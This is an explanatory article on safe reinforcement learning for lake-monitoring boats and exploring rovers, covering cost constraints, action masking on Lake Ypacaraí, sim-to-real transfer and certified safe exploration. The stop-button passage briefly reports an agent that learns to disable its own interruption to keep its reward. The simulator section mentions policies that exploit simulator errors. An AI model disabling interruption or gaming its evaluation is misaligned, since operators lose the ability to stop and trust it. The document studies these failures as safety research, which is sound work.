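# Safe reinforcement learning for environmental monitoring robots

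## How a monitoring robot learns, and where safety can enter

Environmental monitoring robots are vehicles that measure water, air, soil or wildlife in places that are slow, costly or dangerous for people to reach. In *A Survey of Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Robotic Environmental Monitoring*, Sung, Chen and colleagues (2023) divide the robots' work into learning a map of some quantity, locating features such as hotspots on it, and tracking how those features change. They consider it impractical to rely on remote control alone, so the vehicle has to make many decisions itself. One way to produce those decisions is reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward for what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. This trial and error involves mistakes, which on a lake can sink the vehicle.

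*Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Environmental Monitoring* (Bianchi, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes a real boat, small enough to be driven by two propellers, that samples lake water. It has a top speed of 3 metres per second and carries sensors for acidity, dissolved oxygen, conductivity and temperature. It navigates by satellite positioning, compass, sonar and a stereo camera. To patrol a lake, such a boat must return to each part often enough to catch a new spill. To sample, it must choose where the next measurement is worth the battery charge. It must then steer to that point while wind and waves push it and obstacles lie above and below the surface. A collision can let water into the hull and ruin the electronics.

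A boat can already survey a lake on a fixed route of parallel lines, which covers everything and lets the operator inspect the whole route before launch. But the boat spends as long over clean water as over polluted water, and a drifting cloud of pollution can move into a strip it has just left. Zieglmeier and Erdmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Pollution Detection in a Randomized, Sparse and Nonstationary Environment*, studied this kind of search for an underwater vehicle. Their modified learning method clearly outperformed two exhaustive search patterns and Q-learning, a standard algorithm. The comparison supports using learning where the target moves and most of the water is empty, though the method needed considerable adaptation.

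### States, rewards and what the boat cannot observe

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) give the standard definitions in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step the agent, here the boat's control program, observes the *state* of its surroundings (position, speed, distance to the target) and picks an *action*, such as a speed and a heading. The state then changes and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions, and in most current work it is a neural network. The *return* is the sum of all the rewards in a run, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, so that at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. The aim of training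 is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

The steering reward that Bianchi and colleagues use gives the boat 1 for reaching the target and −1 for hitting an obstacle. At every other step, the boat receives α times the distance by which it has come closer to the target, minus a small constant β that penalises long routes. This formula also determines how much collision risk the boat will accept for a shorter route, whether or not the designer intended it to. Suppose β is 0.005, and the boat can take either a short passage between rocks, where it crashes one time in five, or a safe detour of 100 extra steps. Ignoring discounting and the progress term, the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 for the passage and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the detour, so training would favour the passage.

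Real boats rarely observe the full state. *Depth-constrained ASV navigation with deep RL and limited sensing* (Zhalehmehrabi, Meli and colleagues, 2025) studies an autonomous surface vehicle (ASV) whose only depth sensor points straight down, so it cannot detect shallows ahead. This makes the problem partially observable. Instead of the true state, the agent uses a *belief*, a probability distribution over possible states, which it updates from its past actions and observations. The policy then maps beliefs to actions.

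For quantities spread over space, such as depth or pollution, the belief often takes the form of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the quantity between measured points and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. Suppose the boat records 2 m of water at one point and 4 m at another, 10 m further on, and treat both soundings as exact. Before any sounding the model assumes a depth of 3 m everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1 m. It also assumes that the depths at two points a distance r apart have a correlation of exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where the length ℓ expresses how smooth the lake bed is. With ℓ = 10 m the two soundings have a correlation of 0.61 with each other, and the midpoint has a correlation of 0.88 with each of them. At the midpoint each sounding therefore gets a weight of 0.88/(1 + 0.61) = 0.55:

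estimated depth = 3 + 0.55 × (2 − 3) + 0.55 × (4 − 3) = 3 m

variance = 1 − 2 × 0.55 × 0.88 ≈ 0.03, a standard deviation of about 17 cm

Ten metres beyond the second sounding, the same calculation gives 4.2 m with a standard deviation of 74 cm. Forty metres beyond it, the estimate is back at 3 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, because the soundings provide almost no information that far out. A sampling boat can use these estimates to head for places where the uncertainty is large.

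The uncertainty depends on the assumed smoothness, though. With ℓ = 5 m instead of 10 m, the same two soundings leave a standard deviation of 59 cm at the midpoint. A model that assumes a smooth bed will give a wrong depth with low uncertainty above a boulder, and Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues say their own depth estimates are weak around abrupt terrain changes and submerged rocks. The exact method also becomes slow on large datasets. As Sung and colleagues note, its computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so doubling the soundings requires eight times as much, and researchers have proposed many approximations.

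### A limit on cost, and what it leaves open

The boat that chose the rocks did so because one number had to express both progress and danger. A constrained Markov decision process keeps them apart. Each step now carries a cost as well as a reward, say 1 for every second within two metres of the shore, and the problem becomes:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected return of policy π, C(π) is its expected total cost per run, and d is the limit. The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe this weight, λ, as a learned penalty coefficient. Training improves the policy on J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), and after each batch of runs it updates the weight:

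new λ = max(0, old λ + step size × (measured cost − d))

With a limit of 5, a measured cost of 8 and a step size of 0.05, λ rises by 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. If λ was 1.00, each second near the shore now takes 1.15 off the score. If the next batch averages a cost of 4, λ drops by 0.05 to 1.10. The designer only has to choose a limit in seconds, and training adjusts the penalty to enforce it.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound on how far the cost can exceed the limit, on average, under this update. Because λ accumulates every excess over the limit, the average excess cannot be larger than the total growth of λ divided by the product of the step size and the number of updates. If λ climbs from 0 to 10 over 1,000 updates at a step size of 0.05, the measured cost has exceeded the limit by at most 10/(0.05 × 1,000) = 0.2 on average. This average covers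 the whole of training, so early policies that exceed the limit can be offset by later ones that stay well below it. Stooke and colleagues observed the cost swinging in this way in simulated experiments. The swings occur because λ responds to past violations, so it is still low while the cost is climbing and still high after the cost has come down. They damped the swings by adding terms that respond to the current excess and its rate of change.

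Even a policy that has settled exactly on its limit can have accidents, because the limit applies to an average over runs. If the limit is 0.05 collisions per run, a boat that hits a rock in one run of twenty complies. So does a boat under the limit of 5 seconds that spends 100 seconds against the shore in one run and stays clear in the other nineteen. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez list stricter forms, including a cap on the probability that a run's total cost passes some threshold. A cap below 5 per cent would rule out the 100-second run in this example. For a collision that ends the run, a cap of 5 per cent would still allow one in every twenty runs. A constraint that must hold at every time step would rule out hitting the rock, but it is harder to train for. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses methods that replace the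 single λ with a network that gives each state its own weight, and finds that this amplifies the oscillations.

Safety can enter in other places besides the reward and constraints. Designers can remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses (action masking), or restrict where the agent may go while it is still gathering information. After training, formal verification can check mathematically whether the network could give a forbidden command for any input in a given set. While the boat runs, a safety filter can inspect each command and change unsafe ones. One such filter uses a control barrier function, which is non-negative in safe states, to compute commands that keep the boat in those states. An operator can also watch the mission and stop it. Rewards and cost limits influence what the policy tends to do, whereas masks and filters rule out a particular command whatever the policy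 has learned, provided that the map or sensor behind the rule is right.

The operator's stop button also needs care. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez include a mechanism for human intervention in the definition of safe reinforcement learning, but deny that it makes an agent safe by itself. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates one difficulty with a small simulated warehouse. An agent that is interrupted there loses its reward for reaching the goal, so it earns the highest return by first making a detour to disable the interruption. A boat has a similar incentive if its interrupted runs count as failures in training and any of its actions can affect the interruption.

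### Why the boat trains in a simulator

Leike and colleagues also define safe exploration, which requires the agent to respect its safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. In their example, a robot on an island breaks if it enters the water, and it receives its distance to the nearest water as side information. Standard exploration includes some random actions, and nothing in that procedure keeps the robot out of the water. Suppose the lake boat picks one of four headings at random in 10 per cent of its steps, and one heading leads onto the rocks beside it. The chance of a crash is then 2.5 per cent per step, or about 40 per cent over twenty steps along that shore, even if every deliberate action is perfect.

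Deep reinforcement learning needs thousands of interactions, and Bianchi and colleagues point out that failures in the early stages are often unacceptable on a robot. They therefore trained their boat's policy in a simulator with water, waves and weather. Failures in simulation damage no equipment, and many simulated boats can run in parallel, faster than real time.

A simulator differs from the actual lake. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) separates this difference from its effect on a given policy, defined as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, the difference in expected return. Here, "sim-to-real gap" means the effect on the policy, including its safety. A boat may reach its targets almost as often on the real lake as in simulation but touch bottom more often. Return alone can conceal this loss of safety, so testers also have to compare collisions.

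The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues traces the differences to four parts of the system, and each has a counterpart on the boat:

- **Dynamics.** Simplified models cannot fully capture turbulence and complex flow, and simulators rarely include the battery, whose voltage falls under load and takes motor power with it.
- **Sensing.** Simulated noise is usually plain and constant. Real satellite positions suffer from reflected signals, and real noise changes with motion and temperature.
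- **Actuation.** Motors respond late and ignore very small commands.
- **System design.** Messages arrive late or get lost, and the real vehicle may carry safety mechanisms that the simulator lacks.

A policy can also do well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors, and on the real robot such a policy can be dangerous.

Domain randomization is the most common remedy. The simulator varies its physics and sensors during training (hull drag, mass, sensor noise, delays) so that the policy learns behaviour that works across the whole range, which developers hope includes the conditions on the real lake. *World Models* (2026), a survey, considers this often insufficient for dynamics, because the variation takes place within one physics engine whose basic assumptions may be wrong. For example, a boat trained under many wind strengths in a simulator without waves has no experience of waves.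 *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, concludes that developers must test transfer directly in the real world.

The simplest such test is zero-shot transfer, in which the simulator-trained policy runs on the real robot with no further training. Field days are expensive, and tests often include only a few runs. A boat that hits a rock in one run out of twenty on average has a 77 per cent chance of completing five field runs without hitting one. It would take 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash. A few clean runs can show that a policy works outside the simulator, but they are very weak evidence about rare accidents.

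### What an operator may ask

Training and a few field trials cannot rule out a bad decision, so the person supervising the mission needs a way to judge what the boat is doing. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues give a typical question in *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks* (2025): why is the drone sampling from a certain location? A supervisor might also ask why the boat is turning now, with open water ahead. A person cannot read the answer to either question from the network's weights.

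*TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents that pursue several objectives, draws the usual distinction between local and global explanations. A local explanation concerns one decision and often compares it with an action the agent did not choose. An example for the turning boat is that the estimated depth ahead is 0.8 m, below the 1 m limit, and that at 1.5 m the boat would have held its course. The operator can check the depth against a chart and decide whether to intervene. A global explanation describes the whole policy, for example that the boat turns away wherever the estimated depth falls below 1 m and otherwise heads for the least certain part of the map. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) notes that one way to obtain such a description is to fit a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that approximates the policy.

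Summaries of the whole policy and explanations of single decisions are useful at different times. Before launch, an operator wants to know how the boat will behave across the lake, and even a hundred explanations of single turns may not reveal the pattern. During the mission, the operator wants to know why the boat made a particular turn, and a summary that matches the policy in 95 per cent of situations may be wrong about the unusual one that prompted the question.

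## Patrolling Lake Ypacaraí with forbidden moves removed

When the main hazard is a mapped shoreline, a designer can keep the agent off it by removing every move that leads onto land. A group at the University of Seville has developed this form of action masking, which it calls censoring, for boats on Lake Ypacaraí in Paraguay. The lake covers about 60 km². *AquaFeL-PSO* (2022) attributes its pollution mainly to domestic and industrial wastewater from the surrounding towns and to fertiliser that rain and streams carry in from the fields. Nutrients from both feed cyanobacteria, or blue-green algae, which cover the surface and block the light, so the plants below stop producing oxygen and the fish suffocate.

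In *Censored Deep Reinforcement Patrolling with Information Criterion for Monitoring Large Water Resources*, Yanes Luis, Gutiérrez-Reina and Toral Marín (2022) trained a simulated boat to give early warning of such blooms. The boat has two tasks. In the static survey, it has 45 km to map pollution that stays in place. In the patrol, it has 112.5 km and the pollution moves, so water it has already sampled becomes uncertain again. Both tasks are informative path planning, which means choosing a route of limited length whose measurements reduce uncertainty about the whole area as much as possible.

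### A reward for reducing uncertainty

The method divides the lake into a grid of 75 × 60 cells, and a navigability map marks each cell as open or closed to the boat. The boat picks one of eight compass headings, travels 675 m, takes a sample and picks again. A survey of 45 km therefore allows about 67 samples.

The reward comes from the kind of Gaussian model that the previous section applied to depth. Here ℓ = 1,125 m, so successive samples have a correlation of 0.84. Before the first sample, every cell has a variance of 1. The first sample lowers each cell's variance by the square of that cell's correlation with the sampled point. The variance drops to 0 at that point and to 0.30 at 675 m from it, but only to 0.98 at 2.25 km.

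Yanes Luis and colleagues describe the aim as minimising entropy, a measure of how much uncertainty remains about the lake as a whole. For n cells with covariance matrix Σ, given the samples so far, it is:

H = ½ log|Σ| + (n/2) log(2πe)

The reward uses a simpler quantity, the trace of Σ, which is the sum of the variances of all the cells. For each move, the boat receives the amount by which this sum falls. If the sum falls by less than 0.01, the boat receives −0.5 instead, which discourages it from sampling where the variance is already low.

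These variances depend on where the boat has sampled, not on what it measured. A boat that has just recorded a dense bloom earns nothing extra for staying to map its edges. The reward therefore favours efficient coverage of the lake, and any benefit for finding pollution is indirect.

For the patrol, the model adds a term to each old sample's variance that grows with the square of the sample's age. When this term reaches 1, half the original uncertainty at an isolated sampling point has returned. When it reaches 3, which takes about 1.7 times as long, three-quarters has returned. Because the uncertainty returns, the boat can keep earning reward by repeatedly going round the lake.

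### From three images to eight values

At each step the agent receives three images of the lake. One is the navigability map, another is the boat's track so far, with older positions fading out, and the third shows the remaining uncertainty in every cell. A convolutional neural network, a type common in image recognition, turns them into eight numbers, one for each heading. Each number, written Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the boat takes heading a in state s and chooses the best headings afterwards. This is deep Q-learning. After a move that earned reward r and led to state s′, training adjusts the estimate towards:

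r + γ × (highest Q in s′), with γ = 0.99

Because the estimate includes later rewards, the boat can cross well-known water to reach an unexplored bay.

In ε-greedy exploration, the usual method, the boat takes a random heading with probability ε. In the comparison runs, ε fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first 3,000 of 10,000 training missions. The paper's preferred version uses a noisy network, which adds random noise to its own weights each time it computes the eight values. Training also adjusts the amount of noise, so the designer does not have to choose a schedule for ε.

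### Striking out a heading

Before the boat chooses, the program works out from the navigability map which headings would take it onto land and sets their values to minus infinity. Suppose the boat is close to the eastern shore and the network produces these values:

| Heading | N | NE | E | SE | S | SW | W | NW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from the network | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
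| Leads onto land? | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Value after censoring | 2.1 | −∞ | −∞ | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

East has the highest value but is unavailable, so the boat goes south-east. The same rule applies while it explores. If the noise raises east to 3.9 and north to 3.0 and lowers south-east to 2.6, the boat goes north because east is still unavailable. An ε-greedy agent with censoring picks its random heading from the six still allowed. The boat therefore stays on mapped water from its first training mission, when the network's values are still meaningless.

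Censoring also changes the learning target. If the move that brought the boat here earned 0.4, the target for that move is 0.4 + 0.99 × 2.9 = 3.27. Without censoring, it would be 0.4 + 0.99 × 3.4 = 3.77, which includes reward from a move the boat can never make.

The published formula multiplies each heading's value by 1 if the heading is allowed and by minus infinity if it is forbidden. If a program did this literally, a forbidden heading with a negative value would come out at plus infinity, and the boat would choose it. Values can be negative because useless moves incur a penalty of 0.5. The program has to replace a forbidden heading's value with minus infinity instead, as the group's later work describes.

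An agent can also learn the shoreline from experience, as in the group's earlier study, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for the Patrolling Problem of Water Resources* (Yanes Luis, Gutiérrez Reina and Toral Marín, 2020). In the uncensored versions of 2022, a move towards land incurs a penalty of 1 and leaves the simulated boat where it is. The designer has to choose the penalty and decide how many collisions end a mission. Yanes Luis and colleagues argue that both choices are difficult because too many collisions in the training data distort what the network learns, while too few leave it likely to collide. They favour censoring because the boundary is already known and the agent should not spend training time discovering it.

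### What the percentages compare

The authors tested the trained policies in 100 simulated missions from different starting points. The pollution consisted of smooth random surfaces with several peaks, which in the patrol drifted at up to 0.3 m/s. Every rival planner also had to obey the navigability map, so the comparison with them concerns the quality of the routes and not their safety. The lawn mower follows parallel lines. The random-line planner goes straight until it meets the shore and then picks a new direction. The greedy planner always heads for the most uncertain point. The means were:

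| Planner | Survey: peaks detected | Survey: map error | Patrol: peaks detected | Patrol: map error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with censoring | 60% | 0.019 | 72.5% | 0.136 |
| Lawn mower | 39% | 0.121 | 70.0% | 0.342 |
| Random lines | 38% | 0.252 | 32.5% | 0.449 |
| Greedy | 54% | 0.132 | 52.5% | 0.471 |
| Random legal headings | 26% | 0.741 | – | – |
| Coverage planner | – | – | 56.5% | 0.184 |

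(Map error is the mean squared error of a Gaussian process fitted to the samples.)

According to the abstract, the method detects dangerous contamination peaks 37 per cent better. This figure comes from the patrol and compares the method's 72.5 per cent with the four rivals' average of 52.9 per cent. Against the lawn mower alone, the gain is 3.6 per cent, or 2.5 percentage points. Given the spread reported over 100 missions, the standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points, so chance could easily account for it. A peak counts as detected when the model's uncertainty at its location is below 0.05, whatever the estimated pollution there.

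The abstract's 13 per cent improvement in the contamination model is probably a mistake. In the results, 13.7 per cent is the learned planner's own average error in the survey, which is consistent with its mean squared error of 0.019, whose square root is about 0.138. The equivalent figure for the lawn mower, the next best planner, is 0.348. The learned planner's real advantage is therefore much larger than 13 per cent, at least on average. The standard deviation of its squared error is 0.10, five times the mean, so a few missions must have produced far worse maps than the rest.

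The claimed threefold reduction in redundancy is relative only to the method's own variants. Redundancy here means useless moves, those that reduce the uncertainty by less than the threshold. The uncensored noisy network made 2.75 times as many of these moves as the censored one, and the ε-greedy version made four times as many.

Comparing the noisy network with and without censoring isolates the effect of the mask. With censoring, the agent gathered a reported 8 per cent more information in the survey, and in the patrol it needed half as many training missions to reach its final policy. It also collected about 20 per cent more reward in the survey, but some of that gap comes from the scoring, because the uncensored agent incurred collision penalties and the censored one could not collide. The uncensored agents learned to handle the shore fairly well in the short survey, but they tended to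 collide at some point on the longer patrols.

### Several boats on one lake

A fleet needs more than a map of the shore, because the boats can also hit each other. *Deep Reinforcement Multi-agent Learning framework for Information Gathering with Local Gaussian Processes* (Yanes Luis, Shutin and colleagues, 2024) extended censoring to fleets of up to three boats, which all use the same network. At each step, the boat with the highest single value chooses its heading first. The next boat rules out any heading that would bring it within 300 m of the first boat's new position and then chooses, and so on through the fleet.

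The 2024 study also changed the model of the water. An ordinary Gaussian process uses one length ℓ for the whole lake, although pollution varies smoothly in clear water and abruptly at the edge of a bloom. The study instead used 18 local processes spread over the lake, each with its own ℓ and a radius of 1.45 km, and blended their estimates where they overlapped. From 40 samples onwards, this gave about a third less error than a single process using the same samples.

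The reward now also depends on the readings, so boats earn more when a sample changes the estimated pollution map. Boats that cover the same water share the reward. For algae blooms, this roughly halved the final error for every fleet size, compared with a reward based on changes in uncertainty. The 2022 reward gave boats no reason to stay at a bloom, and this weakness therefore measurably increased the error.

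In 300 simulated missions, three boats using the learned policy finished with a normalised error of 0.04 on algae blooms, against 0.10 for the lawn mower and 0.09 for a random wanderer. On smoothly spread pollutants, the learned policy's advantage depended on the number of boats. With three boats, its error was 0.24, against 0.33 for a particle swarm, in which each boat steers towards a mix of the highest readings and the greatest uncertainty. The two methods tied with two boats, and the swarm was slightly better with one, at 0.40 against 0.44. The swarm also modelled the water with a single global process, so the differences in error reflect the water model as well as the planner.

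Later studies kept the method and made the missions more complicated. In *Informative Deep Reinforcement Path Planning for Heterogeneous Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Mendoza Barrionuevo, Yanes Luis and colleagues, 2024), the boats in a fleet differ. For some combinations of boats, the error in highly contaminated areas was up to 82 per cent lower than with lawn-mower or particle-swarm planning. In *Variational model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Non-Homogeneous Patrolling aquatic environments*, Yanes Luis, Basilico and colleagues (2025) had four simulated boats patrol Ypacaraí without knowing in advance where the blooms were. They trained a second network on thousands of simulated pollution maps to fill in the map from the samples collected so far. They report that this system reduced its patrolling score 30 per cent faster than established approaches, with the same censoring and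 turn-taking. In *Optimizing Plastic Waste Collection in Water Bodies Using Heterogeneous Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, Mendoza Barrionuevo, Yanes Luis and colleagues (2025) divided a fleet into scouts that locate floating plastic and cleaners that collect it.

### No learned patrol on real water yet

*Towards an Autonomous Surface Vehicle Prototype for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Díaz, Yanes Luis and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's test of a real boat, a catamaran with two thrusters, on Lago Mayor, an artificial lake in a park in Seville. The boat followed planned waypoints for about 3 km, measured depth and water quality, and sent its data to a university server. The paper lists planning by deep reinforcement learning as future work.

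By February 2026 the group had also built software that lets the same planning code run in a simple simulator, with a simulated autopilot and on a physical boat. In *A Unified Experimental Architecture for Informative Path Planning*, Mendoza Barrionuevo, Seck Diop and colleagues (2026) used it for water-quality monitoring with a real vehicle. They name a greedy planner, one based on Bayesian optimisation and one for systematic coverage, none of which is a learned policy. Their overview of earlier work lists the 2024 learned fleet as having no real implementation. As far as the group's publications show, none of its learned patrol policies has run on real water, on Lake Ypacaraí or elsewhere.

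The prototype ran for about two hours at 1 m/s, which is roughly 7 km. The simulated survey of 2022 is 45 km, more than six times as long, and the patrol is more than fifteen times as long. Díaz and colleagues say that extra batteries could double or triple the endurance, but one boat still could not complete the survey.

The other obstacle is the assumption that pollution varies smoothly across the lake. To map Lago Mayor, Díaz and colleagues started with a correlation length of about 80 m and allowed the model to adjust it between 55 and 110 m. Lago Mayor is much smaller than Ypacaraí, so the same length may not apply there. But if pollution in some bay of Ypacaraí varied over 80 m, samples 675 m apart would provide almost no information about the water between them, and the boat would still collect reward for reducing the model's uncertainty there.

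### How far the mask protects the boat

Censoring prevents every collision with the mapped shore if the map is correct and the boat goes exactly where the program sends it, but these conditions are hard to meet.

The simulations assume that the boat reaches every target point without trouble. A real boat can choose a permitted heading and still drift onto the rocks if a thruster fails or the wind overpowers its motors. The 2022 method also defines a dangerous move by its end point, so it could permit a 675 m move that begins and ends in open water but crosses a narrow spit of land. The Seville prototype partly addresses this because its onboard software plans a feasible route to each waypoint, but that planner also needs a good map.

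The maps in these studies are coarse. In the 2024 simulations one cell is about 290 m wide, so a cell that contains both water and a jetty must be marked entirely open or entirely closed. Marking it open means the mask permits a collision, while marking it closed prevents the boat from sampling the water near the shore. The map also stays the same from one mission to the next, so when the water level falls and exposes a mudbank, the program will keep treating the bank as navigable until somebody corrects the file.

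The 2024 study assumes that nothing moves on the lake except the fleet, but people use Ypacaraí for recreation in summer. The published procedure also doesn't fully prevent collisions within the fleet, because it compares only the boats' positions at the end of each move. If two boats start 580 m apart and each moves to the other's position, they finish 580 m apart, well outside the 300 m limit, but they meet head-on halfway.

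Censoring also removes a possible second safeguard. An agent penalized for collisions in training learns some tendency to avoid the shore. A censored agent has never experienced a collision, so its values for headings that lead onto land are arbitrary. In the example above, the heading with the highest value pointed at the shore. If the map is shifted by one cell or fails to load, nothing in the policy will keep the boat away from the shore.

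However, a mask is easy to inspect and change. It covers only known hazards, but an operator who learns of a new sandbank can forbid moves into its cells, and the boat will avoid them from its next move without retraining. The boat's route may become less efficient because the network was trained on the old map.

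## Exploring ground whose hazards are not yet known

Action masking keeps a boat off the shore of Lake Ypacaraí because the shore is already mapped. A rover on unsurveyed ground has no such map and has to find craters and soft sand by driving. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) simulates a ground robot that starts in a small safe region and must reach a goal among unmapped hazards. The robot also slips, so it often misses the spot it aimed for. It learns the terrain on site, one measurement at a time, and plans its route over the part it can certify as safe, rather than training a policy by reward.

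### Certifying a cell before driving onto it

The idea of certifying ground step by step goes back to *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016). They divided terrain into cells, each with a safety value that must stay above a threshold. For a rover, this value could be how much steeper the ground could get before the vehicle tipped over. They demonstrated their algorithm, SafeMDP, on digital terrain models with a rover exploring an unknown map.

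The rover measures the safety value as it moves, and a Gaussian process estimates the value in cells the rover has not visited. The algorithm uses the pessimistic end of each estimate to decide what is safe. Suppose the estimated safety value at the rover's position is 1.0 above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves a margin of 0.6.

The algorithm also needs a limit on how fast the safety value can change with distance, called a Lipschitz constant. If the value can fall by at most 0.2 per metre, the margin at a distance of d metres is at least 0.6 − 0.2d. This is positive for every cell less than 3 metres away, so the algorithm can certify those cells before the rover visits them. If the rover then drives 2.5 metres and finds a pessimistic margin of 0.5, the algorithm can certify cells up to 2.5 metres further on. Beside a crater the margin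 might be 0.1, so the algorithm could certify only the next half metre. The rover therefore advances in shorter steps as it approaches a hazard.

A rover can get trapped in a cell that is itself safe, such as the flat floor of a pit whose banks are too steep to climb. Turchetta and colleagues therefore certify a cell only if the rover can reach it from ground it has already certified and can return there without leaving safe ground. They prove that, with high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe cell and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. It does not explore safe areas that it could reach only by crossing unsafe ground, such as a plateau on the far side of a ravine.

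SafeMDP tries to map this whole reachable area, even if most of it is irrelevant to the rover's task. The same three researchers, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, changed this in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) with a second algorithm, GoOSE, which they present as an add-on to any ordinary exploration program. The program proposes a destination, and GoOSE tests whether the rover can go there safely. GoOSE keeps an optimistic set of cells that could still turn out to be safe, alongside the pessimistic set of certified ones. The rover drives only on certified cells and takes measurements that help determine whether the destination is safe. If GoOSE cannot certify the destination, the program has to propose another. GoOSE needed significantly less data than earlier methods in their experiments.

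### Allowing for slips

SafeMDP and GoOSE assume that every move ends in the intended cell. In the grid version of Safe Stochastic Explorer, however, a robot that tries to move up reaches the cell above with probability p and otherwise lands in one of the two cells diagonally above. Shinde and colleagues set p to 0.35 in their main grid test, so the robot misses its intended cell 65% of the time.

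Their safety function measures danger, and the robot must keep it at or below 4. The pessimistic estimate is therefore the upper one. After each measurement, the program extends the certified region in three steps:

1. It finds all cells whose danger stays within the limit on the pessimistic estimate.
2. Among these, it keeps the cells from which the robot can return to the region it had certified before. A return move must have some chance of making progress and no chance of leaving the cells found in step 1. The program repeats this check for every cell where a slip could leave the robot, until no more cells drop out.
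3. It then keeps only the cells that the robot can enter by a move whose possible landing cells have all passed step 2.

The robot can move up only if the cell above it and the two upper diagonal cells are all safe. It cannot use a passage one cell wide, because any move inside the passage could end outside it. GoOSE would allow the robot to drive straight through.

The return rule guarantees that the robot gets back with probability 1, but it sets no deadline. Suppose the last move home works 35 per cent of the time and every slip leaves the robot in a cell from which it can try again. The chance that it is still outside after ten attempts is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3 per cent. A battery-powered robot may not have enough charge for many more attempts.

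The program chooses the next measurement as in GoOSE. Among the uncertified cells that may be safe, it picks those closest to the goal. It then sends the robot to a certified cell near them where the estimate is still uncertain enough for a measurement to help. Whenever the robot slips off course, the program replans from the new position.

### Results on simulated ground

The simulated world is a square of 20 × 20 units with several hazards. Danger is highest at the centre of each hazard and falls with distance, and it adds up where hazards overlap. By the published formula, the danger from a single hazard exceeds the limit only within half a unit of its centre, or two grid steps.

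For comparison, Shinde and colleagues ran GoOSE on the same eight layouts. They modified it to check the estimated safety of its next intended position and to replan if that position looked unsafe. They also tested both methods in a continuous version of the world, where each step is half a unit long and slips follow a normal distribution.

| World | Method | Reached the goal | Entered unsafe ground | Neither |
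|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 runs | GoOSE | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| Grid, 80 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Continuous, 425 runs | GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% | 8.4% |
| Continuous, 425 runs | GoOSE, relaxed | 48.2% | 51.3% | 0.5% |
| Continuous, 425 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% | 22.8% |
| Continuous, 425 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed | 88.5% | 9.9% | 1.6% |

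On the grid, the difference is far too large to be chance, and it comes from a single change, because both methods estimate danger in the same way. Even with no violations in 80 runs, the true violation rate could be as high as 3.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The robot also explored an average of 1,747 states per run, compared with 564 for GoOSE. Shinde and colleagues count this in their method's favour, since a violation ends a run early. But the figure also includes any detours on the way to the goal, which would use battery charge on a real robot.

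The continuous version gives weaker protection. Tracking exact safe regions is impractical there, so the program assesses one candidate position at a time and makes a pessimistic estimate of the danger across the full range of places where the robot might end up. Shinde and colleagues drop the return rule in this version. The robot still tries to avoid unsafe ground, but it can get stuck.

The robot also needs protection between the end points of a step. Suppose danger can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. On a step of half a unit, danger could rise by 0.5 up to the midpoint and then fall again. The planner therefore lowers the danger limit at both ends from 4 to 3.5. Shorter steps would need a smaller reduction.

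### The price of caution

In the continuous test, 97 of the 425 runs ended with the robot neither at the goal nor on unsafe ground, because the pessimistic estimate had left it too little usable ground. Shinde and colleagues propose relaxing the estimate gradually. Whenever the program finds no useful place to measure, it reduces the number of standard deviations in the pessimistic estimate by 1 per cent, down to a minimum of 1.45. At that minimum, a position that only just passes has about a 7 per cent chance of being unsafe, provided the model's uncertainty is right.

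Relaxing the estimate cut the unfinished runs from 97 to 7, with 77 more arrivals at the goal and 13 more violations. This may be a good trade-off for a vehicle that somebody can tow out of the mud, but it probably isn't for one that nobody can recover. Shinde and colleagues suggest that the program could report the reduced safety level to a user before the robot moves, so that a person makes this choice.

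When the variance of the slips was tripled, the method without relaxation became too cautious and reached the goal less often, although its violations rose more slowly than GoOSE's. The relaxed method did best overall.

The ground robot has only driven in simulation. The hardware test used a robot arm that had to push its way across a table between Pringles cans weighted differently with rocks and packing foam. Danger depended on how far a can tipped and how close the arm was to it. The arm crossed two arrangements of cans without exceeding the danger limit, while a comparison program that drove straight at the goal knocked cans over. Because that program ignored safety, the test cannot show how much the allowance for uncertain motion contributed.

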